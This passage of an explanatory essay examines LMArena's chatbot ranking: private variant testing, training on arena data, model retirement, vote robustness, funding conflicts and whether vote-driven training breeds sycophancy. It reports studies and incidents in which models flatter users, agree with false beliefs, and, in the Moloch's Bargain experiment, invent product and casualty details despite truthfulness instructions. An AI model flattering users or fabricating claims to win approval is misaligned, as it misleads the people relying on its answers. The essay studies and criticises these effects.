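They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from LMArena. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and picked the better one. The researchers also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

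| Share of LMArena data in training | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The increase from 23.5% to 49.9% is 26.4 percentage points, or 112% of the starting value, which is the relative gain given in the paper's abstract. That percentage is large partly because the starting value was low. Even the best copy only matched Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

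The experiment is good evidence that training on conversations from LMArena helps a model answer questions from LMArena. The researchers held the training budget constant, so the effect can't come from extra training. The experiment is much weaker evidence about the ranking because no human voted, as Arena fairly objected. The researchers chose ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with LMArena's human ranking, but that correlation was measured across existing models. It doesn't guarantee that a model trained to do better on ArenaHard will gain as much with human voters.

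We also can't infer from the 112% improvement how much a leading company would gain. Nearly three-quarters of the improvement came from going from no LMArena data to 30%. OpenAI and Google have had huge numbers of conversations with their own customers to learn from, so they may already have had most of that benefit. The researchers argue that their estimate is conservative, because large companies could have five to ten times as much LMArena data and would use it more skilfully. Nobody outside those companies can check which effect is larger.

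Singh and colleagues read the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, meaning the model had adapted to one test without improving in general. The scores do show that the training added no academic knowledge. But a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how well a model explains a recipe or fixes a program, which are things people ask for on LMArena. To tell overfitting from real improvement, the researchers would have needed open-ended questions from people who don't use the site, and judges who checked the answers.

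### When the rank moves and the model doesn't

A model can also rise or fall because of what happens to other models. In early 2025 LMArena listed 47 of its 243 public models as retired. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 had almost stopped appearing in battles, so LMArena had largely dropped at least 158 without announcing it. The 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and 88% to 89% of the open ones.

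Retiring old models makes sense, since votes on them give visitors little information. But a retired model keeps its old results while the prompts change. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would have had few chances to win votes on Russian prompts.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with four imaginary models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D in 90% of battles on the first task but only 20% on the second. Most of the early battles used the first task, and most of the later ones used the second. The ranking was correct when the researchers kept D in for all 2,000 battles. When they retired D halfway through, the final order of all four models changed, and model A fell even though its ability was the same in both cases. The example proves that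 early retirement can distort a ranking, but it doesn't measure the distortion on LMArena, where the questions changed more gradually.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different method in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They removed whole models from records of past contests, recalculated the scores, and found that removing an influential model could reorder many of the others.

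Individual votes can also affect the ranking. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few votes would have to be deleted to change the model in first place. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, deleted the most influential ones and recalculated the ranking in full. In an old set of 57,477 LMArena votes, deleting two was enough for one version of GPT-4 to replace another at the top. In both deleted votes, the new leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th, and such an upset affects a score far more than an expected result does.

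This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied, and any procedure that must put one of them first will depend on a few votes. Huang and colleagues got a similar result for professional basketball, where deleting 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team. They also chose the votes whose deletion would affect the ranking most. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues randomly altered up to 30 votes in the same data, the changes had very little effect. Their own method needed five deletions to change the leader. Across their datasets, putting one model ahead of another by more than the confidence intervals allow took on average about 13 times as many changes as merely putting it ahead.

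The ranking from MT-bench, a smaller test with 80 prepared questions and expert judges, was much more robust. Huang and colleagues had to delete 92 of its 3,355 votes to change the leader, which they attribute to the expert judges and carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, so two of them are less likely to be nearly equal.

LMArena's main table now uses millions of votes, so two votes would matter only in an almost exact tie. Such ties still occur, and because LMArena no longer lets models share a rank, a few votes can decide which company is first. Researchers have also shown that people could distort the ranking with dishonest votes. LMArena tries to prevent this with filters and other safeguards.

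### What LMArena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. LMArena has adopted one of them in full.

| Recommendation in 2025 | LMArena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every private variant | Private results go only to the developer, which may withdraw a model during testing |
| Set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time | Developers may test multiple variants, within the system's capacity |
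| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Show models according to how uncertain their scores are | Public models normally have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | A public list since June 2025 |

In an introduction to the company, LMArena explained that it keeps scores from private tests unpublished because people should be able to use a ranked model and check the result for themselves. That is a sensible reason to leave unreleased models out of the table, but it doesn't explain why LMArena couldn't print the number of variants a company tested beside the score of the one it released. Readers could use that number to estimate how much of a new score is due to luck.

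The "preliminary" label gives readers part of this warning. It applies more widely than the label LMArena first promised, which would have covered only companies that tested more than ten models at once. However, the policy doesn't specify how many fresh votes a model needs before LMArena removes the label.

The rules on substitution are now much stricter. According to Arena, a company that wants a score before a model's official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. It must also release the model within two weeks and keep it available for at least 30 days. If the released model differs, LMArena removes it from the ranking until it is retested. Under these rules, Meta would have risked removal by using its experimental Maverick to advertise the downloadable one.

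Companies may also have lost a smaller way to improve their ranking. In April 2026, Arena's policy still let a company choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, for its public model on the site. Such instructions can make a model's answers longer or friendlier without changing the model. The current policy no longer mentions this option, but it doesn't forbid it either.

In mid-2025 LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its public ranking from 1 July, with the models' names, so that anyone could reproduce it. By April 2026 its policy offered only "a fraction of the data".

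## Does competing for votes change how models behave?

Developers can train new models on the prompts and votes that LMArena shares with them. The strong reading of Hind's "arena gaming", that competing for votes leaves users with worse models, depends on developers doing this. The Llama 4 case can't show whether that reading is right, because Meta tuned one version to win votes and released another.

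Critics usually worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users even when this makes its answers less accurate. If voters favor answers that say they are right, a company that trains on their votes may teach its model to give such answers.

### From a vote to a trained model

A developer can use a vote for training if it also has the prompt and the two answers. LMArena says in its company introduction that it shares a percentage of its data with developers "to help them improve their models", and that companies testing there learn "what tone feels more human". It doesn't name any company that trains on the votes.

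With enough of this preference data, the developer can train a reward model, a program that scores how much people would like an answer. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which the ranking also uses, but here each answer gets its own score, called a reward. If one answer's reward is 0.5 higher than another's, about 62% of people would prefer it.

The developer then has the chatbot write many answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what it does in an idealised case. After training, the probability of an answer is proportional to

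old probability × e^(β × reward)

where β stands for how strongly the training favours high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the untrained model agrees 30% of the time and corrects the user 70% of the time. Suppose also that 62% of voters prefer the agreeing answer, so its reward is 0.5 higher.

| Strength of training (β) | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
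| 2 | 54% |
| 4 | 76% |

A modest majority of voters can therefore produce a model that agrees most of the time. If 62% of voters preferred the correction instead, the model would agree about 5% of the time at β = 4.

Light training moves a model towards whichever type of answer has the higher average reward, which may not be the type that wins most comparisons. Suppose an answer that corrects the user is compared with ten that agree. It loses narrowly to nine of them, which each get 55% of the votes, but beats the tenth, which is grossly flattering, with 99%. Agreement wins nine of the ten comparisons but has the lower average reward, so training would favour the correction.

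Shapira and colleagues then tested publicly available reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses got the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers also had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where endorsing responses had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Although the reward models scored corrections higher on most questions, a model trained with RLHF was still more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

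LMArena may make sycophancy worse because voters judge the answers to their own prompts. Someone with a false belief can ask a question based on it and then vote on the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that votes by the people who wrote the prompts produce more sycophantic models than votes by independent judges, but they didn't test this.

### Goodhart's law in numbers

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose voters respond to a model's accuracy and its charm, each out of 100, and care more about accuracy:

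score = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × charm

| Model | Accuracy | Charm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year's model | 70 | 50 | 62.0 |
| New version, improved in general | 76 | 54 | 67.2 |
| New version, tuned for votes | 66 | 75 | 69.6 |

As long as companies are trying to build better models, the score is a fair guide to accuracy. But a company that wants the highest score will release the version tuned for votes, which scores 7.6 points higher than last year's model and is 4 points less accurate. With these weights, trading a point of accuracy for more than 1.5 points of charm raises the score.

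The example assumes that making a model more charming makes it less accurate, and that the company considers only the score. If a company can make its explanations clearer without adding errors, competing for votes does no harm. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on LMArena conversations, for instance, its score on a test of academic knowledge barely changed.

Some evidence suggests the trade-off can be real, though. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that models trained to sound warmer made more mistakes, and the increase was larger when the user stated a belief. Those models were trained for warmth directly, so the result doesn't show how much warmth LMArena's voters demand.

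### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

The best-documented case of user feedback making a released model worse is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

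OpenAI had combined several changes in one update. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, while others involved memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

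The tests before release are also relevant to LMArena. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, how much they used the model, and which answers they preferred side by side. The users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went ahead because users had reacted well.

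This episode is good evidence that rewarding what people like in the moment can make a model worse. But it's weak evidence against LMArena, because the feedback came from OpenAI's own customers and OpenAI didn't mention the ranking in its explanation. If anything, it shows that a company can produce a sycophantic model without a public contest.

### Do LMArena's voters reward flattery?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for flattery in 12,759 LMArena votes on conversations in which the user had made a claim. A language model graded how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the claim deserved agreement.

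The winning answer agreed with the user more than the losing answer did in 28.4% of cases and less in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. In the other 51.8%, the two agreed equally. The researchers made the same calculation for Community Alignment, a dataset of judgments by annotators in five countries.

| User's claim | Gap in LMArena votes | Gap in Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +1.5 |
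| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the results weaken the simple story that human votes teach models to flatter. Their conclusion is reasonable for preference data in general, since much of the agreement that people reward is deserved. The results are less reassuring about LMArena, where the largest of these gaps is for moral claims that the grader judged to be wrong. A visitor who wants to hear that it was fine to lie to a friend seems fairly likely to vote for the model that says so. The gap on LMArena was also larger for high-stakes claims (16.3 points) than for low-stakes ones (7.8 points).

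The two answers in a battle usually come from different models and differ in many other ways, so some of the gap may reflect clearer writing or better reasoning. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) avoids that problem with a controlled experiment, in which participants rated a sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than those of a less sycophantic one. The result was the same for hypothetical situations and live conversations. People seem to like sycophancy, but neither study trained a model on their preferences.

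### When do models become sycophantic?

If votes were the main cause, models should become much more sycophantic when developers train them on preferences. This training, which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, usually comes after two other stages. The model first learns to predict text, which produces a base model, and then learns to imitate example answers.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage. One of their three tests measures how often a model sides with an opinion that the user has stated, where 50% would be neutral:

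| Model | Base model | After example answers | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Preference training raised Tülu 3's score by 7.2 points and left SmolLM3's unchanged. OLMo 3's largest rise, 11.7 points, came after preference training, when its developers trained it on tasks whose answers a program can check. Across the three tests and three models, preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

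These results are strong evidence against the idea that preferences are the main source of sycophancy, at least in small open models, but they don't rule out a role for preferences. Yang and colleagues point out that many of the example answers were written by larger commercial models that had been through preference training themselves. A small model could therefore learn sycophancy from preferences indirectly. This is plausible because *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the choice of model used to generate training data can make another model more sycophantic, even when the data are neutral.

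Earlier studies had traced sycophancy to almost every stage of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue convincingly that the studies disagreed because they had measured two different behaviours. Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions. When a prompt already contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model moved towards that answer, and moved further if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. But when a user objected after the model had answered, base models mostly kept their answer, while every version with later training dropped it more often.

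It is therefore after pretraining that models learn to give in when users object, so human preferences could contribute. But LMArena's votes are unlikely to be a direct cause. Few visitors ask a follow-up question, so most voters never see a model respond to an objection.

### Training models to win over an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closest to testing the causal claim. El and Zou trained two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to compete at three tasks and measured what else changed. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

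For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, chose the one they preferred, and the researchers trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked new texts for false or harmful content. The table gives the results of the second method:

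| Model and task | Wins against the untrained model | Texts with false claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Llama, social media | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it put the death toll at 80, where the article had reported at least 78. The models did this despite instructions to stay truthful.

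The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%. Disinformation remained uncommon despite this large relative increase, and Llama's disinformation on the same task fell while its popularity rose. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Its election figures come from different models, with the gain in votes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen.

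The pattern still deserves attention because harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem that El and Zou examined. They also checked one result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. But all the trained models had learned from the readers' choices, so without a copy trained on randomly chosen texts, it is unclear how much of the increase came from the competition and how much from the extra training.

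These numbers may not apply to LMArena, because a salesperson's job is to persuade, while most visitors to LMArena want an answer to a question. But El and Zou's readers saw only the finished texts, without the product descriptions or articles, so they couldn't tell when something was made up. LMArena's voters are in a similar position whenever they ask about something they don't know.

### How far does the comparison with social media go?

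Hind's word "viral" suggests a comparison with social media, where posts compete for likes and people learn to write what gets likes. LMArena has the same public scores and competition for attention. It also records immediate reactions, since visitors vote after reading an answer and don't come back to report whether the advice worked.

On social media, though, people can see who wrote a post and how many others liked it, so popular accounts and posts tend to become more popular. LMArena's blind votes prevent this. Each answer also appears to only one visitor, so an outrageous answer can't spread through the site the way a post can. News of a model's rank can spread, but only after people have voted.

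Someone on social media can also try ten posts in a day and repeat whatever works. Training a large model takes much longer, so feedback comes more slowly, although a company that privately tests many variants at once makes up for some of the delay.

AI companies have another reason to be careful because they sell access to their models, whereas social networks earn most of their money from advertisers who want users' attention. A programmer who pays for a model will soon notice if its code doesn't run. This protection is weaker for personal advice, because people who rate a flattering model more highly may also be happier to pay for it. Yang and colleagues mention a backlash from users who had come to depend on GPT-4o.

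AI companies also face many other tests, whereas nobody publishes accuracy scores for most social media accounts. In the Goodhart example, the model tuned for votes would score 66 on an accuracy test where last year's model scored 70, and customers and journalists could see the drop. But testing only helps with problems that someone tests for, and in April 2025 OpenAI wasn't testing its updates for sycophancy before release.

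### Other causes of the same change

A company that ignored LMArena would still have reasons to make its models more pleasing. It can learn from its own customers' ratings, as OpenAI did, and people who enjoy using a chatbot are more likely to keep paying for it. If its models then became friendlier and rose in the ranking, an outsider might wrongly conclude that the company had trained them to do well on LMArena.

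Automated judges can produce a similar effect without human votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. For each value, they trained copies of a small Llama model to score well with an AI judge, some under marking instructions that emphasised the value and others under instructions that played it down. The instructions for social harmony, written by another AI model, were to reward answers that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained under instructions that emphasised the value agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference was small but went in the same direction for all 20 values.

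Some sycophancy also appears after training. When the researchers put a one-paragraph description of the user before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Many chatbots now remember their users in a similar way. A new visitor to LMArena has no such profile, so the votes can't explain this increase.

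Companies' recent launch announcements also suggest that they now care more about programming and long tasks than about popularity. A friendly tone doesn't raise a model's score on a test that only checks whether a program works.

Checkable tests have problems too. *The Benchmark Trap* describes a suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench, a test of software repair. The paper also argues that benchmarks in general, not just arenas, determine which systems companies build. Training on checkable tasks doesn't prevent sycophancy either, as OLMo 3's late jump shows.

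### What study would isolate the ranking's effect?

To measure the effect of the votes, researchers could train three copies of one model for the same number of steps: one on LMArena's votes, another on the same number of ratings from a chatbot's ordinary customers, and the last on votes by people who had checked the facts. All three would compete in new blind battles and take the same tests of accuracy and sycophancy. If the copies trained on LMArena's votes and on customers' ratings both became more popular and less accurate, the problem would be training on human approval in general. If only the LMArena copy did, critics would have a much stronger case against the site.

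Collecting enough new votes is feasible. *RSI Arena* (2026) ran its own blind battles for four days, online and at a conference in San Francisco. Some battles included an off-topic answer to catch careless voters, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. A second contest produced 1,319 valid votes. If all of those votes had compared the same two models, they would have been enough to measure the win rate to within about three percentage points.

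Such an experiment would show how the votes can change a model, but not whether the ranking makes companies use them that way. To find that out, an auditor would need LMArena's battle results for each privately tested variant and the developer's internal test results for the same variants. The auditor could then count how often a company released the voters' favourite when another variant was more accurate.

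Without access to those records, researchers could study what happened when LMArena introduced style control, which reduces the reward for long answers. If companies were training for the ranking, their models' answers should have become shorter once people began to quote the corrected scores. The change should also have been larger at companies that advertise their rank than at those that rarely mention it. Comparing the two groups would account for trends that affect every company, such as customers growing tired of long answers. The groups may differ in other ways, so researchers would also need to check that both groups' answers had been changing in length at a similar rate before the new rule.

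## Can the ranking stay neutral when the companies it ranks pay for it?

LMArena's private test records would help show whether developers build models to please its voters. The company that holds those records now earns its money by selling evaluations, and its customers include the developers it ranks.

### From student project to business

When it was a university project, the site ran on volunteers' work, academic funding and sponsorship. Zhang's *LMArena*, a company profile from Contrary Research, lists Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab and the venture capital firms a16z and Lightspeed among the early sponsors.

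On 17 April 2025, LMArena's founders said they were setting up a company called Arena Intelligence Inc., as SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported. In its own announcement, LMArena said it hadn't fully worked out its business model but expected demand from AI companies, including the developers of the models it ranks. It promised that the ranking would never be biased towards or against any of them.

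| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | First investment (seed round) | $100 million |
| September 2025 | Launch of the paid service, AI Evaluations | |
| January 2026 | Second investment (Series A) | $150 million, at a valuation of $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | Announcement of annualised revenue | $100 million |
| October 2026 | Third investment (Series B) | $200 million, at a valuation of $3.1 billion |

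The first amount comes from an LMArena press release (2025). The January valuation, which includes the new money, comes from *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), an announcement by Cooley, the company's law firm. HedgeCo.Net reported the October round in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

Annualised revenue is a recent period's income scaled up to a full year. When Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive, announced the June figure (Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*), the company was earning roughly $8 million a month and had not yet earned $100 million in any one year. Annualised revenue had been $30 million at the time of the January round, so it had more than tripled in about six months.

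The October investors valued LMArena at about 31 times its annualised revenue. At that price they are paying mostly for future growth, which gives the company a strong reason to sell more to its existing customers.

### What customers buy

According to LMArena's launch announcement, AI Evaluations offers detailed reports based on visitors' votes, samples of the underlying feedback so that buyers can check the reports, and agreed delivery dates. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation to become the neutral benchmark* (2026) describes what AI developers want as a diagnostic breakdown. Such a breakdown might show that a model does well overall but loses long conversations about programming.

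The ranking, the battles and access to the models remain free. LMArena promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", and to offer flexible prices to non-profit institutions and makers of open-weight models.

So customers are buying information rather than a place in the ranking, but that information can help a developer climb. Under LMSYS's published rules (2024), developers could ask for early access to data that included their own model's answers, and the public would later get the same data. For the paid service, LMArena promised only that "key datasets" would stay public.

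Sacra, a firm that estimates the finances of private companies, says LMArena's revenue rises with the number of battles, votes and prompts a customer uses. LMArena therefore earns more when a developer tests more. If developers pay for their private tests, as seems likely, the public limit on variants that *The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended would now reduce LMArena's income.

LMArena probably has reasons besides money for not setting such a limit. It defended the testing of multiple variants in spring 2025, months before it had a product to sell, although its founders were already thinking about selling evaluations. But changing the rule would cost LMArena more money now than it would have then.

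### Do the ranked companies fund LMArena?

The news site TechCrunch has reportedly described LMArena as funded by the companies it ranks. That could mean they own part of it or buy its services, and the evidence for these two claims is very different.

None of the named investors is a major developer in the ranking. UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led the first round with a16z and the second with Felicis. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the third. The venture arms of Salesforce and Dell invested in October. Other investors may be unnamed, since LMArena's May 2025 list ended with "and others", but there is no public evidence that a leading AI developer owns a share.

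However, several of these investors own shares in ranked companies. Khosla Ventures was an early backer of OpenAI, Lightspeed led an investment round at Anthropic in March 2025, and a16z led one at the French developer Mistral in 2023. Each firm could gain if the developer it backed ranked higher. Nothing suggests that any of them has tried to influence the scores, but a reader who sees only the names of LMArena's investors would not know about these shareholdings.

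The evidence on customers is stronger. Zhang names OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as primary customers. This doesn't prove that all four pay, because Zhang wrote around the time the paid service opened and counts uses, such as private testing, that developers had before then. But *Benchmarking and Advancing the Progress of All AI Models*, a post by Senkut, Deng and colleagues published by the investor Felicis, says that leading model developers use the paid product. Sacra infers from the speed of growth that early revenue came from a few large contracts with leading AI developers and other big companies. Arena's FAQ lists "enterprises, model labs, and developers" as buyers without naming any.

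TechCrunch's description is therefore fair if it refers to revenue, but the public record doesn't support it if it refers to ownership. Revenue may be the bigger worry for neutrality because a customer that pays by use can stop running tests, whereas an investor in a private company usually can't sell its shares quickly. If five developers supplied four-fifths of LMArena's $100 million in equal amounts, losing one would cost the company $16 million a year, about a sixth of its income. LMArena doesn't publish each developer's actual share of revenue.

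LMArena is also trying to sell to other businesses. TBPN Digest reports that LMArena is extending its rankings to professions such as law and medicine to help companies choose between models. If hospitals and law firms supplied most of its revenue, LMArena would depend less on the developers it ranks.

### What worries Hind

According to OwnYourAI's summary, Hind sees LMArena's move into business as a threat to the contest's independence. Quantum Zeitgeist describes his point more generally, saying that commercial interests, private testing and the drive for attention make it harder to pursue scientific knowledge.

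Hind's paper appeared three months after the paid service opened and before LMArena announced its revenue. His concern has become more serious as that revenue has grown. It also fits his larger argument about attention, because LMArena gains when companies publicise their ranks. The free ranking is the best advertisement for the paid service, since a developer has little reason to buy a report on how LMArena's visitors vote unless other people care about the result.

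The defence in TBPN Digest is that selling ranks would destroy LMArena's product, because customers pay for a neutral judgement. This is persuasive as far as outright cheating goes, because the biggest customers are rivals. If Google learned that OpenAI had bought ten points, it would have good reason to stop paying and tell the press.

But rivalry between large customers doesn't protect anyone else, because LMArena could treat those customers equally and still write rules that favour them as a group. For example, a rule that lets every developer test as many variants as the system can handle suits OpenAI and Google equally well, so neither has a reason to complain. It disadvantages smaller developers, which have fewer variants to test, and readers, who don't know how many versions a company tried.

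*Investing in LMArena* (Midha, 2025) offers another defence, that no business will rely on AI systems evaluated by their own creators. Midha's firm, a16z, had just invested in LMArena, but the point is reasonable, because an evaluator paid by developers is still more independent than developers grading themselves, and someone has to pay for a site with 10 million monthly users.

That business is also hard to run. A rival called Yupp gave people free access to models and sold evaluations to AI developers. It attracted more than 1.3 million users and some paying developers, but shut down at the end of March 2026 because it had not found enough demand, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果* (2026). With less competition, LMArena has more power to refuse a customer's demands, but developers and readers have fewer alternatives if they lose confidence in it.

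### The FrontierMath case

OwnYourAI's summary uses FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that OpenAI paid for, to illustrate the effects of hidden funding. Few people knew of the payment when OpenAI announced o3's score of about 25% in December 2024. Epoch AI, the research organisation that built the benchmark, acknowledged the support only in a late revision of its paper. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions.

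Epoch AI accepted much of the criticism in January 2025. It said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement, and that it should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material, and that Epoch was holding back some problems to check results independently.

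In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%. That doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers, because OpenAI's earlier figure came from a different version of the model, and Epoch noted that OpenAI may also have used more computing power and a different selection of problems. But the hidden funding still gave people who would have trusted the first result a reason to doubt it.

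Unlike FrontierMath, LMArena has no answer key that a customer could see in advance, and it openly says that it sells evaluations to AI developers. As with FrontierMath, though, some information is unavailable to readers. They can guess that the company at the top of LMArena's table is a customer, but they can't look up how much it pays or how many private tests it ran.

### Do LMArena's safeguards address the conflict?

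LMArena cites its published rules, open-source code, released data and research grants as evidence that people can trust it. Each is useful, but they were mostly designed to show that the method is sound, not that LMArena treats customers and non-customers alike.

LMArena's rules offer the most direct protection. Under its April 2026 policy, once LMArena starts testing a public model, it can't stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end. A customer therefore can't hide a bad result for a model already on sale, but it can still withdraw an unreleased one. The policy also leaves LMArena much discretion, including over when to retire a model and when to adjust how often one appears. LMArena writes and interprets the rules and can change them, and the policy doesn't provide for an outside body to check that it applies them equally.

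LMArena's ranking code was public when LMArena was a university project. In announcing its newer package, Arena-Rank, LMArena admitted that nobody had maintained the public version since the project became a company. Arena-Rank provided an up-to-date public version, which makes it hard to hide a bias in the formula itself.

But a company that wanted to favour a customer would have easier ways to do it. Suppose a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 decided battles against equally strong opponents, and a filter for suspicious votes removes 100 of its losses and none of its wins. Its win rate rises to 50.5% and its score by about 3.5 points, enough to overturn a one-point lead like the one in the software category. Someone who ran the published code on the remaining votes would find nothing wrong, though there is no evidence that LMArena has done this.

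Only the full data would reveal such a filter, and LMArena releases very little of it. The company said in its January 2026 funding announcement, *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, that visitors had cast 50 million votes since the previous May and that it had released data on 145,000 battles, equal to about 0.3% of those votes. In 2024 LMSYS had promised to share 20% of its votes periodically, which would have been 10 million.

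LMArena has good reasons to hold data back. Conversations can contain personal information, many of the newer votes concern images and video, and publishing more prompts would make it easier to train models for the ranking. But the last reason is hard to reconcile with LMArena's practice of giving conversation data to developers that test unreleased models, expressly to help them improve. The April 2026 policy no longer includes the old 20% cap on these samples. The companies with the most to gain from the data can get some of it privately, while outside researchers have to work with a small public sample.

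Arena's research grants could help keep the ranking neutral. Its *Supporting Independent Research in AI Evaluation* offers up to $50,000 per project, and some projects also get access to data under agreed conditions. Researchers work independently by default. One of the first seven grants went to Steven Wu and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon University, who are studying whether cheap training on people's preferences can game the ranking. Funding that study suggests that Arena wants more than flattering research.

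Even so, the programme is small. Seven grants of the maximum size would cost $350,000, little more than a day's revenue at the June rate. Arena chooses the projects, and only tenure-track faculty at US institutions can apply, which excludes Hind in Manchester and the industry researchers behind much of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Judging by their titles, the seven projects are about statistics, training and models' abilities, and none appears to be about how LMArena treats its customers.

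An outside auditor could test the ranking's neutrality without publishing anyone's conversations. The auditor would need the full vote records, the list of customers and the log of private tests. It could then recalculate the table and check whether paying companies' models appeared more often, had fewer votes filtered out or lost their "preliminary" labels sooner than other companies' models did. LMArena already gives selected academics access to data under confidentiality terms and could offer an auditor the same. The need for an audit has grown since October 2026, when the company introduced an index of how far AI systems depart from human values and began grading its customers on safety as well as popularity.

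## Would other ways of testing models avoid the problem?

Many prominent rankings of AI models don't count votes, including the safety index that LMArena introduced in October 2026. Some use exam questions, some use games, and some record what happens when people use a model for real tasks. People's preference for long or friendly answers has less influence on these rankings. But developers can train for any measure they understand, and first place in any ranking is good publicity.

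### Scoring agents while they work

Agent Arena, which LMArena opened on 4 June 2026, ranks AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out a job. Visitors bring their own work, and the site assigns each session a model at random. In one week they set 160,480 tasks, Arena (2026) reported when it explained the method. Visitors don't compare two answers. The site originally combined five signals from their sessions:

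| Signal in June 2026 | What counted in a model's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user pressed "approve" for the task |
| Praise and complaint | The user's messages contained more praise than complaint |
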